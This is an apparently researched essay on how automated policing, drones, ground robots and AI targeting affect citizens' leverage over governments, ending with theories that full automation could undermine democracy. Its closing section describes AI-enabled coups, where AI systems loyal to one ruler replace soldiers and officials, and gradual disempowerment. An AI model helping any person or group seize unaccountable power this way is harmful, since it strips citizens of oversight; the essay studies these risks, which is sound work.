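The best statistical evidence on automated policing comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues' *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province. They used news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. They also searched about 3 million government contracts for those in which police and other security agencies bought services from facial recognition companies.

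They first showed that more unrest than usual in a prefecture led its security agencies to buy more facial recognition AI the next quarter. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to tell whether it works. A simple comparison of prefectures could make it look useless or even harmful.

Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but which local police cannot control. They used an algorithm to predict when conditions favoured unrest in each prefecture, based on 18 measures of rain, thunder and other weather, and on whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether favourable conditions produced less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

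Beraja and colleagues found that conditions favorable to unrest raised it less where police had more AI. They measured everything in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a quantity typically varies. Where police had an average amount of AI, a one-unit improvement in conditions for unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 units. Where they had one unit more AI, it raised unrest by about 0.69 units, a reduction of a quarter. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Neither cameras without the AI nor AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had a clear effect, which suggests the result does not simply reflect richer or better-run local governments.

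The main estimate is not very precise. In two of its four versions, it meets only a loose statistical standard, under which chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. Although nobody controlled the weather, prefectures chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought a lot may also have cracked down in other ways. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for police hiring. Beraja and colleagues say they do not claim that China's stability comes mainly from AI.

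They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. This is direct evidence of machines replacing some police work. The shift to desk jobs also moves officers away from the street, where protesters might win them over, although an analyst who checks face matches in an office can still refuse to cooperate.

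### Preventing a protest and breaking one up

Beraja and colleagues measured whether unrest occurred, so their results are better evidence about preventing protests than about defeating crowds that have already formed. In November 2022, after their data end, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions, despite one of the densest surveillance systems in the world. Police then used phone records and cameras to find participants and detained some of them over the following days and weeks, which made protesting again riskier. The government dropped most of the restrictions in December.

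In March 2025 Hungary's parliament tried to deter people from attending Pride events by passing a law that let the police ban the events and use facial recognition to identify and fine those who attended. At least 100,000 people marched in Budapest on 28 June anyway, and the police later said they would not fine them. Cameras might have identified many of the marchers, but punishing so many people would have hurt the government politically, with an election due the following spring.

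UN investigators said in March 2025 that Iran had used drones, facial recognition and a phone app for reporting offenders to enforce its rules on women's headscarves. Nine months later, those tools did not keep crowds off the streets. The government stopped the uprising with armed men, so it still depended on their obedience when it was in the most danger.

Breaking up a mass protest takes thousands of soldiers or police, who must all obey at about the same time, in public, where they can see whether their colleagues are obeying. Arresting the organizers before a protest forms takes far fewer. Suppose a movement depends on 500 organizers and it takes four officers to arrest one of them. If the police know who the organizers are, 200 officers working in teams of four, with each team making one arrest a night, could detain them all in ten nights. The ruler can choose those 200 for their loyalty,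 and they will never have to face a crowd. Without technology to identify the organizers, he might not know whom to arrest until the movement had filled the streets.

Automated policing can reduce the protection that soldiers' refusals give protesters long before machines can clear a crowd from a square. Grewal notes that police regularly agree to repress protests, while armies are less predictable. In the 40 cases Croissant and colleagues studied, the dictator needed the army because the police had failed to stop the protests. If surveillance helps the police stop more protests while they are small, fewer will grow to the point where soldiers must decide whether to fire.

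## Surveys and experiments on war, sacrifice and public demands

Soldiers can restrain a government by refusing orders, and voters by turning against its wars. If machines did the fighting, voters would have less reason to object and perhaps less reason to expect anything in return. Researchers have tested parts of this idea with survey experiments, in which they describe a war or a policy to people, vary one detail at random, and compare the answers. The random variation makes it fairly clear that the detail caused any difference, but the answers are only what people say about an imaginary situation.

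### Drafts and support for war

Horowitz and Levendusky (2011), in *Drafting Support for War*, tested whether the way an army recruits affects Americans' support for a war. Support was lower when the army used conscripts, and the result held when they repeated the test.

Some of that opposition is about who has to serve. In *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, Kriner and Shen asked Americans about defending South Korea. Being told that the draft would return lowered Democrats' support for the war, but by less if they were also told that it would spread the sacrifice more equally. Neither piece of information changed Republicans' support in that experiment, although Peace Science Digest's summary of the study reports that the draft reduced support in both parties.

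The Vietnam draft lottery provides a better test than an imaginary draft. In December 1969 the US government drew birthdays at random to decide the order in which it would call up young men. Erikson and Stoker used this lottery as a natural experiment and found that exposure to the draft moved men towards left-leaning views on policy, according to *War, solidarity and welfare attitudes* (Frizell, Muliavka and colleagues, 2026).

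Even so, Margulies finds little evidence in earlier research that countries with conscription start fewer wars. One possible reason is that a government can draft people whose votes it doesn't need. Before the draft lottery, local officials in the United States had considerable say in whom to draft, and counties with uncompetitive elections had a Vietnam War death rate 32 percent higher than counties with competitive ones. The gap closed after the lottery began.

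The effect of a draft on war may also depend on how much public support a leader needs. Warren's *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War* presents a mathematical model in which conscription leads to more war than a volunteer army when leaders need only weak support to start a war, and to less war when they need strong support. If the model is right, ending the draft removes a restraint mainly in countries where the public already has a say.

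Americans' support for a military operation also depends partly on believing that the soldiers favour their own deployment, according to research that Krebs and colleagues discuss in *Do Soldiers Get a Say?* (2025). Machines have no view about being sent to war, so a government that used them would not have to persuade voters that its forces wanted to go.

### Drones and casualties

In an experiment that Lawfare describes, the political scientist James Walsh gave people different accounts of an American attack and asked them to rate their support on a four-point scale. The accounts included a raid that would cause about 25 US military casualties, a drone strike that would probably fail, and a drone strike that would kill civilians. Expected military casualties reduced support, but civilian deaths seemed to reduce it more.

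Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested whether drones make Americans more willing to use force, and reported "important but nuanced" effects. A weakness of such experiments is that people's answers may reflect beliefs about the mission as well as the weapon. A president may choose drones when a ground attack would be unusually dangerous, and people who read about a drone strike may guess this.

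McDonald and Walsh (2020) therefore repeated the design in three new experiments, telling people that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. Support then did not differ between drones and troops. So voters may not become more warlike just because they hear that machines will do the fighting, but Walsh's earlier result suggests that they do respond when told how many military casualties to expect. All these experiments concern single attacks, and years of soldiers' deaths might affect opinion much more than one sentence in a survey.

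Fewer casualties are a benefit regardless of their effect on public opinion. Walsh and Schulzke point out that drones can protect soldiers and, because they are more accurate, may also reduce the danger to civilians. It would be wrong for a government to keep soldiers in danger so that voters pay attention to its wars.

Whether machines save lives overall depends on how many more wars governments fight and who dies in them. Suppose a country fights one war a decade, in which 1,000 of its soldiers and 5,000 foreigners die. If machines save nine in ten of its soldiers but make wars 50 percent more common, its own deaths fall from 1,000 to 150 a decade, while foreign deaths rise from 5,000 to 7,500. If the machines also halve foreign deaths in each war, foreign deaths fall to 3,750 a decade, and both groups are better off. In the first case, voters would see far fewer of their own soldiers die,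 and nearly all the people harmed by the change would be unable to vote in that country.

### Taxes and borrowing

Machines cost money, so an automated war could still burden voters. *Borrowing Support for War* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2017) reports experiments in the United States and Britain that compared support for wars funded by taxes with support for wars funded by borrowing. According to Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War*, support was "around 15%" lower when taxes funded the war. Support fell among supporters of different parties, in both countries and for different types of conflict.

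Governments can avoid much of this opposition by borrowing. During the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the Bush administration cut taxes and the United States paid for the fighting with debt, according to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*. Only a small share of Americans served. A government that fought with machines and borrowed money could spare most voters from fighting, and from paying for the war until the debt came due.

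People may accept a war tax more readily when they think their country's survival is at stake. In a survey reported by Bukvy (*Majority of Ukrainians back increased war tax*), most Ukrainians supported a higher war tax. The American and British results may therefore apply mainly to wars that voters see as optional.

### Taxing people whom the state has favoured

Other experiments test more directly what people want from government. Alvarado's *Compensation and Tax Fairness* (2024) examined the principle behind the fair-burden argument, that higher taxes can make up for unequal treatment by the state. She surveyed 6,341 people in the United States, Australia, Chile and Argentina, but asked none of them about a war.

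Each person saw pairs of imaginary taxpayers and chose which one in each pair should pay the higher tax rate. Alvarado randomly varied the taxpayers' incomes, where the money came from, and how much of it they already paid in sales taxes. The money might come from effort, luck, family background or a state benefit, such as a government bailout of the taxpayer's business. Changing the source from effort to a state benefit made people 21 to 33 percentage points more likely to choose that taxpayer for the higher rate, depending on the country.

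That comparison exaggerates the effect of state favour, because it also removes the effort. Luck is a better comparison, since a lucky person has not earned the money either. State benefits still had a larger effect than luck in all four countries. Income mattered most, but 18 to 30 percent of the choices based on a state benefit were to tax the poorer of the two taxpayers more heavily. People on the left and right responded to state benefits about equally. But the experiment made everyone choose someone to tax more heavily, so it shows whom people would tax first, not whether they want higher taxes overall.

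*When do people support taxing the rich?* (2025), by Alvarado, Querubin, Scheve and Stasavage, describes a later British experiment that did measure support for higher taxes on the rich. The researchers divided nearly 4,000 people into four groups. One group received no information, and the other three read that the Covid-19 pandemic had affected rich and poor unequally. One of those three also read that the government's lockdown policies were responsible, and another also read that the government had failed to tax excess profits.

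Learning only about the unequal effects did not increase support for taxing the rich. Support rose only when people also read that the government was responsible, through either action or inaction. A message that policy favoured the rich can therefore raise support for taxing them even without a war. In an automated war, resentment of weapons suppliers' profits might lead to demands for higher taxes only if voters attributed the profits to a political choice, rather than just to luck or good business.

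### A reminder of war in Russia

Thinking about a war does not by itself make people want to tax the rich. *The effect of war on redistribution preferences* (Zakharov and Chapkovski, 2023) reports a survey of 3,920 Russians in December 2022, ten months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some people answered questions about the war before questions about government help for the poor and unemployed, and others answered them after. Asking about the war first reminded people of it, but the questions included no claim that policy had favoured the rich.

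The reminder had no clear effect on the sample as a whole. Among the half who supported the war more strongly, it increased support for redistribution by 0.107 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th to the 54th percentile. Among the other half, it reduced support for redistribution by 0.084 standard deviations, though this decrease could be due to chance.

Part of the increase came from greater trust in the government. The reminder did not make people more likely to think income differences were too large, as it might have if they had been thinking about unequal sacrifice. Loyalty to a government at war is a weak basis for bargaining with it, since a person who trusts the government more may accept whatever it offers. The Russians in the study were online workers, were younger than the population as a whole, and lived under a government that punished opposition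 to the war.

### What Ukrainians wanted and what they got

Ukraine is a recent test of the fair-burden argument in a mass war. The defence ministry reported mobilizing more than 850,000 people by 2023, above the 2 percent threshold for mass mobilization. In March 2023, researchers telephoned 1,001 people in government-controlled areas and asked them to suggest fair rates for an extra income tax to pay for reconstruction. Muliavka and Frizell (2025), in *Solidarity and Social Justice*, report average answers of 12 percent for the poor, 22 percent for people on average incomes and 44 percent for the rich. These rates would be added to a flat income tax of around 20 percent.

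About 70 percent of Ukrainians surveyed thought that the rich were suffering less from the war, and 83 percent thought that some people were profiting from it. Those who agreed more strongly with these statements wanted steeper taxes on the rich. But this does not show that the war caused their views on tax. In 2012, 84 percent of Ukrainians already said the government should reduce income differences.

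The kind of sacrifice also mattered. Using the same survey, Frizell and colleagues found that people whose finances had worsened most prioritized social spending about half a standard deviation more than people whose finances had improved. People who lived close to the fighting did not prioritize it more, but they were relatively more willing to donate to Ukrainians in other regions. An automated war that killed few soldiers but destroyed many people's jobs and savings might therefore still produce strong demands for government help.

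Frizell and colleagues also cite a study of Switzerland, which was neutral in the Second World War but was accidentally bombed a few times by Allied aircraft. In referendums soon after the war, voters in the bombed municipalities gave more support to unemployment insurance and full employment policies. They wanted more protection after experiencing danger, even though their country had not sent an army to fight.

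Ukraine's tax system changed little. In 2024 the government raised its military tax, a levy on income, from 1.5 to 5 percent, but everyone paid the same rate. It also put special taxes on the profits of financial institutions. Muliavka and Frizell attribute the lack of progressive reform partly to foreign aid, which reduced the need for tax revenue, and partly to political parties shaped by business interests. Martial law also prevented the national elections due in 2023 and 2024, so voters could not vote out politicians who ignored them. Larger changes could still come after the war, as they did in Germany and Austria after 1918.

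Some rich Ukrainians may also be able to protect themselves from public anger. Nitsova's *Public Support for Redistribution from the Superrich* reports a wartime experiment in which Ukrainians favoured redistribution from oligarchs who had first made their money illegally, but opposed it from those who had been in the country when the invasion began, had given large amounts of aid, or had supported soldiers and civilians. AI owners who supplied a popular war effort on generous terms might win similar protection, even if the war made them much richer.

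### Why opinion is not bargaining power

An opinion gives people leverage only if someone in power loses something by ignoring it. In a democracy, that is usually votes, but a popular policy may win very few. Suppose 70 percent of voters favour a tax on the rich, but only 2 percent would change parties to get it. If rich opponents can pay for a campaign that moves 3 percent of voters the other way, a party loses support by proposing the tax.

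Tax policy can differ greatly from public opinion. People in Chile and Argentina preferred to tax higher incomes at higher rates, yet Alvarado notes that Latin American tax systems are highly regressive. *When do people support taxing the rich?* suggests that demands for such taxes in Britain during the pandemic came to little because political leaders did not take up the argument. In 1920, by contrast, the prospect of a Labour government gave Conservative MPs a reason to accept the excess profits tax.

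These experiments change only what people read about a war, so none of them tests what happens when a government stops needing soldiers. If machines replaced soldiers, surveys might find people just as keen to tax the rich, while the government had less reason to give them what they wanted.

The American, British, Australian, Chilean and Argentine experiments show how people respond in countries where they can already vote, so the results are most useful for predicting what voters might demand while elections still work. They do not show what rulers would concede to people without votes. A survey of Prussian workers in 1910 would probably have found overwhelming support for equal suffrage, but the workers did not get it until the monarchy fell.

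## How far machines have replaced soldiers by 2026

Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, yet both armies are short of soldiers. In September 2026, Russia lost 46,230 soldiers killed or too badly wounded to return, about 70 percent of them (32,739) to drones, according to the Ukrainian figures in Rushton (2026), *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*.

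The total is hard to reconcile with other evidence about the Russian army. The Insider's *Mobilization 2.0* (2026) estimates that Russia recruits 20,000 to 30,000 people a month. If it were permanently losing 46,000, its force would be shrinking by at least 16,000 a month. But Vladimir Putin said about 700,000 troops were in the combat zone in September 2025, and gave the same figure that December and in June 2026. Western intelligence puts the gap between casualties and recruitment at only 6,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Military Recruitment Plummets 10% in August Despite Record Payouts*. Ukraine is probably counting many men who later return to duty. The drones' share could still be about right, though it may be too high because drones film their own hits, while artillery hits often go unrecorded.

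Most attack drones still have a human pilot, who is a soldier the state had to recruit. So even if drones cause 70 percent of casualties, that does not mean machines have replaced 70 percent of soldiers.

### Ground robots

Drones have made it very dangerous to move near the front. The zone where they routinely hit people and vehicles now reaches about 20 kilometres, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Trucks can no longer safely deliver food and ammunition or evacuate the wounded, so Ukraine increasingly uses small remote-controlled ground vehicles instead.

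Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Almost every brigade now has a robot unit, and the vast majority of missions are simple supply runs. October's total averages about 1,000 missions a day along a 1,250-kilometre front, or less than one per kilometre a day. Units earn points towards new equipment for each mission they log, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping.

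Russia also uses ground robots to carry supplies. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, and that these losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The General Staff's own count is only 3,213 since 2022, so at least one figure is unreliable. If the account of Russian supply runs is right, an army still needs people to take over when it loses robots faster than it can replace them.

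### Positions taken or held without infantry

In 2025 a Ukrainian unit held a position for 45 days using one robot armed with a machine gun. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, describes this in Tucha (2026), *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. According to Amir (2026), *'Not 300 but almost'*, the robot worked about two days at a time, so people had to keep servicing it. In another operation, the unit used robots to capture Russian soldiers and take ground.

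Zinkevych now commands NC13, a unit that uses ground robots only for attacks. It reports more than 60 assaults and special operations in nine months, 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines and over 400 strikes. He says destroying a dugout used to take up to eight soldiers and now takes two robots carrying explosives. The unit's advertised figure of 6,000 "lives saved" counts people it would otherwise have sent on missions. Most of them would presumably have survived, and the same soldier could be counted several times.

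The largest reported robot assault was a failed Ukrainian attack near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. Russian sources said in early November 2026 that it involved 28 armed robots. Defense Express's *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists two with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with anti-tank weapons and eight built to blow themselves up. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that no soldiers took part and that Russian drones stopped the attack. Axe expects later attacks to do better, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

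Robots have been more successful at supporting soldiers. During Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in autumn 2026, they cleared 30 kilometres of mines in two nights, according to UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi*. Human sappers would otherwise have done this work. Tucha reports that Ukrainian forces recaptured 176 square kilometres and took at least 250 prisoners in the operation. Robots can therefore take over some of the most dangerous jobs in an offensive, but nobody has yet shown that they can hold a large area for long without infantry.

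### Why both armies still need recruits

Ukraine's armed forces grew from 130,000 active personnel in 2014 to just under one million by 2025, according to *Clinician Assessed Rates of PTSD and Complex PTSD in a Medical‐Rehabilitation Sample*. The 2025 figure is about 2.6 percent of an estimated population of 39 million, so Ukraine still relies on mass mobilization in the most drone-heavy war in history.

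Very few of Ukraine's soldiers are in the forward trenches. Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres. If the whole front were held that thinly, 1,500 to 3,000 soldiers could cover it at any one time. Yet analysts estimated that Ukraine was short of 300,000 personnel, and many front-line units had only 50 to 60 percent of their intended personnel. Soldiers outside the trenches fly drones, fire artillery, move supplies, run air defences, train, and replace the dead and exhausted.

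The troop shortage also limits what Ukraine can gain from its drones. ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026) reports that commanders lack the troops to exploit the advantages drones give them. One deputy battalion commander said he had barely enough people and equipment to hold his sector. In this situation, drones make additional soldiers more useful, much as tanks did in the world wars.

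Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, said in August that Ukraine must mobilize at least 30,000 people a month (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine must mobilize at least 30,000 people per month, Budanov says*). But about 2 million men were evading service in early 2026, and some 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission. Attacks on draft officers have become more frequent.

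Russia has a similar problem. It signed up about 234,000 contract soldiers in the first eight months of 2026, according to estimates by the economist Janis Kluge cited in The Insider. That was 10 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, despite higher payments and more coercion. Regional authorities reportedly have to recruit 409,000 over the full year. In September Putin raised the authorized number of active-duty troops to 1.55 million (The Moscow Times, *Putin Orders Russian Army to Increase Troop Size to 1.55M*, 2026), the fourth increase that year (Euronews, *Putin expands army for fourth time this year as war losses mount*, 2026).

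### What the soldiers get

Neither government has offered new political rights in return for service. In June 2026 Ukraine introduced higher pay and fixed terms of service, with new contracts that guarantee six months away from duty afterwards (The Irish Times, *Ukraine's army reforms aim to tackle chronic manpower shortage and exhaustion*, 2026). *Promised discharge, but no trust* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that only about 8,600 people signed in four months, because troops doubted that the army would let them go. That is about 2,150 a month, or about 7 percent of what Budanov said the country needed.

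A government short of soldiers has a strong reason to break a promise to discharge them, which is the commitment problem Ticchi and Vindigni describe. Granting the vote cannot solve this problem in Ukraine, because Ukrainians already have it.

They have still had some influence over who has to serve. Ukraine lowered its minimum draft age from 27 to 25 in 2024, but did not draft younger men even when American officials urged it to. In August 2025 it began letting men aged 18 to 22 leave the country. A year later, officials were discussing "radical" changes to mobilization, possibly including the draft age, so younger men may lose this protection.

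Russia relies on money to recruit soldiers. It pays a signing bonus before the fighting, so a recruit doesn't have to trust the government to pay it later. But a bonus already paid gives him no reason to fight hard, which may be partly why the army also relies on threats. Record bonuses have forced regions to cut civilian spending, UNITED24 Media reports.

The Kremlin has ordered a forced mobilization only once in this war, in autumn 2022, and hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. Putin has since tried hard to avoid another, according to *Ukraine reveals latest intelligence on Russia's mobilization plans* (York, 2026). Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia nevertheless plans to mobilize 600,000 people over 2026 and 2027. Eckel reports in *Russia Still Needs More Soldiers* that no formal call-up had come by mid-October, though coercive recruiting continued across the country.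 Even under a dictatorship, ordinary people can make conscription difficult enough that the government prefers to pay volunteers. Russians have gained money and a delay this way, but no more say in how the country is run.

### The people behind the machines

A drone crew usually includes a pilot, someone who navigates or watches a second video feed, and someone who prepares the drone and its explosives. Crews also rely on repair workshops and people who reprogram drones to get past enemy jamming. Nobody has published a full count of drone personnel in either army. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's separate drone branch, said in 2025 that it made up about 2 percent of the armed forces and caused about a third of confirmed Russian losses. That would be roughly 20,000 people, but many more drone crews serve in ordinary brigades. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in January 2026 that Russia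 had about 80,000 people in its drone forces and planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year.

Factories employ many more people, although drone assembly may need few of them. If Ukraine builds 4 million small drones a year and each takes five hours to assemble, the work comes to 20 million hours, or about 11,000 full-time jobs. The whole Ukrainian defence industry employed around 300,000 people in 2024, and Russia's about 3.8 million by its government's count. Both countries also rely heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, so some of the workers their drones depend on live abroad and cannot vote in either country.

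Industrial workers may take on soldiers' importance in war without gaining much of their bargaining power. Ukraine exempts arms workers from the draft, and around a million men in essential jobs of all kinds had such exemptions in 2025. The exemption shows how much the state needs these workers, but it also weakens their position, because a man who loses his job can lose his exemption and be sent to the front. Martial law also bans strikes. In Russia, the drone factory at Alabuga in Tatarstan has recruited students and young women from Africa, who have little political influence.

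### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, an AI system from the software company Palantir that sorts through intelligence and helps staff choose targets. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. At the time of the strike, Maven reportedly ran Claude, an Anthropic AI model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part,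 if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Whatever caused the error at Minab, a shorter process gives fewer people time to notice a mistake or object. This could weaken human restraint on the use of force even where a person still approves every strike.

Maven mainly saves staff time. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an American army corps using it could use about 20 people for targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cuts the targeting staff by 99 percent, but the invasion force had well over 100,000 troops, so the saving is less than 2 percent of the whole force. Faster targeting lets an air force destroy more in a day, but it does not replace the soldiers who occupy towns and guard roads, who have historically far outnumbered those choosing targets.

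### Conscription returns to Europe

Several European governments watching the war in Ukraine have decided that they need more soldiers. Lithuania, Sweden and Latvia already brought back conscription between 2015 and 2024. The main changes since then are as follows.

| Country | Change | Numbers planned | What recruits get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | Two months' compulsory training for men, from early 2026 | About 4,000 a year | About €1,100 a month and preference for public jobs |
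| Denmark | Draft lottery includes women who turn 18 from July 2025; service lengthens from 4 months to 11 | 6,500 a year by 2033, up from about 4,700 | Pay and allowances |
| Germany | Men born from 2008 must answer a questionnaire about military service, from January 2026 | 260,000 active troops by 2035, up from about 183,000 | For volunteers, about €2,600 a month before tax |
| France | Voluntary ten-month service, from summer 2026 | 3,000 in the first year, 10,000 a year by 2030 | At least €800 a month |

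Germany has not restored the draft itself. Under the law the Bundestag passed on 5 December 2025, by 323 votes to 272, parliament would have to vote again before the army could compel anyone to serve. The Social Democrats, one of the governing parties, had insisted on trying volunteers first. On the day of the vote, school pupils in many cities skipped lessons to protest. The first men who must answer the questionnaire were 16 or 17 at the general election in February 2025, so none of them could vote for the parliament that passed the law.

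None of these laws extended the vote or raised taxes on the rich. Nearly all adult citizens can already vote, so recruits have mostly received wages and help with their careers. Germany loosened its constitutional limit on borrowing and paid for rearmament largely with debt, which spared voters a visible war tax. Britain does plan to lower its voting age to 16, and ministers have pointed out that 16-year-olds can join the armed forces. But they also mention that 16-year-olds work and pay taxes, and Britain has no conscription.

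The forces are small by historical standards. Germany wants 260,000 active troops and 200,000 reservists, which together would be about 0.5 percent of its population. Croatia and Denmark will each train about 0.1 percent of their populations a year. Reserves would build up over time, but none of these countries is close to mass mobilization. The laws show only what governments think they will need, and military planners have misjudged future wars before. A country may also train conscripts partly because it cannot yet buy enough machines.

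### Replacement or higher productivity

Automation in 2026 mostly makes each soldier more productive. It has replaced people in some jobs, such as carrying supplies under fire, clearing mines and sorting through intelligence. It has also shifted some of armies' dependence to drone crews, engineers and suppliers. Even so, each army in Ukraine still needs tens of thousands of recruits a month.

However, machines can replace many soldiers without the army getting smaller. Without drones and robots, Ukraine might have needed many more infantry to hold the same front, or it might have lost ground that it still holds. Nobody can observe how many more soldiers it would have needed. Machines may also have replaced recruits whom Ukraine could not find. If so, the two million men avoiding service put much less pressure on the government than they would have without the machines.

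A robot that saves a soldier's life may not reduce the number of people a government must persuade or compel to serve, if the soldier then does another job in the same army. NC13's robots spare troops from assaults, but nearby brigades still want those troops.

A long war between similarly equipped states would be convincing evidence that mass manpower no longer decides wars if one side sharply cut its recruitment and still held or gained ground. For example, Ukraine might halve its intake from 30,000 a month to 15,000 for a year and still hold its front line, without a ceasefire or a Russian collapse. Any count of the people needed to fight would have to include operators, repair crews and arms workers, since a state that moved people from trenches to factories would still depend on them. It would also have to include foreign troops and workers in foreign factories, because a state can replace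 its own people with another country's.

One such case could be due to luck or an unusually incompetent enemy, so it would take several to settle the question. An earlier sign would be that commanders could take and hold ground with the machines they had, and no longer blamed failures to do so on a lack of people. In October 2026 a Ukrainian defence ministry official was still telling reporters that "there just are not enough people."

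## What full replacement would do to citizens' hold on governments

Several writers have argued that democracy would be in danger if machines could do everything that soldiers and police now do. They usually also assume that machines would take over most paid work. Their argument has five premises.

1. People who hold power share it with everyone else partly because they need everyone else's cooperation.
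2. Machines will fight, police and do most paid work more cheaply than people can.
3. The machines will obey whoever runs the government.
4. Sharing power will still be expensive for those at the top, mainly because voters will tax them.
5. No other restraint will be strong enough to make them go on sharing it.

If all this is true, citizens will either lose the vote or keep one that changes very little. The history of voting rights moderately supports the idea that rulers share power because they need people, though the evidence is stronger for fear of revolt as a motive than for the need for soldiers. Machines were nowhere near replacing all soldiers and police in 2026. If they ever did, the outcome would depend on whom the machines obeyed, how much the rich stood to lose from democracy, and what else restrained them.

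### How the versions differ

Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk set out an early version of this argument in The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* (2016). They took from Acemoglu and Robinson the idea that elites compare what they would lose by accepting democracy with what it would take to suppress it, and they argued that automation raises the first and lowers the second. As wages fall, more people will want to tax the rich, and the rich will have more to lose. Machines would be less expensive than human soldiers and police and easier to keep loyal. Unrest would also do less damage, because an automated economy could keep running through a general strike. Drutman and Mounk want governments to redistribute wealth early, while voters can still insist on it.

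Ben Garfinkel reaches a similar conclusion by looking further back in history. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred, so he would worry about its future even without a theory of why it spread. He also expects voters to demand more redistribution once wealth plainly has little to do with effort, which would give the rich a stronger reason to resist.

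The rich may fear voters less if they can move their wealth abroad. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, argues that digital know-how is useful almost anywhere, so its owners can escape heavy taxes and have less reason to oppose democracy. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, considers the possibility that data and computing power will be more like oil, which stays in the ground and leaves its owners exposed to whoever governs. Both could be partly right, because a company can copy an AI model to another country in hours but can't move a data centre or a power station that quickly. If owners accept democracy because voters can't tax them, as Boix's argument suggests, then democracy survives partly because voters can achieve less with their votes.

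*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that democracy could fade without anyone powerful deciding, as in the accounts above, that it is no longer worth keeping. People influence a state by voting, but also because it relies on them as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this reliance matters more. Governments would give those jobs to AI for ordinary reasons, such as keeping up with rival countries, saving money and reducing corruption. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. Citizens would find it harder to understand or challenge the result.

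Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about deliberate seizures of power but relies on the same idea of dependence. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society. If AI systems loyal to him did all those jobs, he would no longer need to keep anyone content, including the allies who helped him take power.

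von Knebel is unusual in ranking the dangers. He reviewed research on why democracies arose and why they lasted, and concluded that the automation of work, together with the inequality it may cause, is the greatest threat. He gives automated armies and cheaper repression only a contributing role. However, he did not measure the two threats against each other. He also concentrated on reforms that rulers had started or helped along and set revolutions aside, which probably makes force look less important than it was. During a revolution, a government's survival may depend on whether its soldiers obey.

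Ranking the threats may be a mistake, because either the power to strike or the power to disobey orders might be enough to protect democracy on its own. Suppose an elite would gain 25 by ending elections, but would lose 30 from a general strike and another 30 from police disobedience. If machines replace only the police or only the workers, the loss falls from 60 to 30, which is still more than the gain, so the elite leaves elections alone. If machines replace both, the loss falls to zero and the elite gains by ending elections. Citizens could therefore lose most of their protection without noticing any change in how their government treated them.

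### If no soldiers or police are needed

Full replacement would end the exchange channel, because a government that recruits nobody has no reason to offer recruits anything. Most citizens of democracies would lose nothing immediately, since they already have the vote, but some immigrants would lose a route to it. Since 2002, the United States has let foreigners serving in its armed forces apply for citizenship without the usual waiting period, and well over 100,000 have become citizens through military service. People under dictatorships would also lose the chance that a desperate war would force their rulers to bargain with them.

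The threat channel would become much weaker. No mass army would come home armed and angry after a war, and a government could put down a revolt without asking anyone to shoot their neighbours. Hariri and Wingender found that better-armed autocracies have withstood popular resistance more easily, and those autocracies still relied on human forces. An autocrat might also become safer from his own generals, which better weapons alone have not achieved. People could still sabotage power lines and data centres, but a handful of extremists could do that as easily as a popular movement.

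The fair-burden argument might survive in another form. Families could no longer complain that the state had conscripted their sons, but civilians might suffer more. Gartzke argues in *Democracy and Robots* that destroying an enemy's robots may not hurt it enough to make it give in, so each side will be tempted to attack civilians. The survivors could reasonably ask people who had profited from the war to pay more tax. Alvarado's experiments also suggest that people want to tax those the state has favoured, even when there has been no draft. But the fair-burden argument has raised taxes mainly where voters had some power over taxation, so it cannot replace the leverage people would lose through the other channels.

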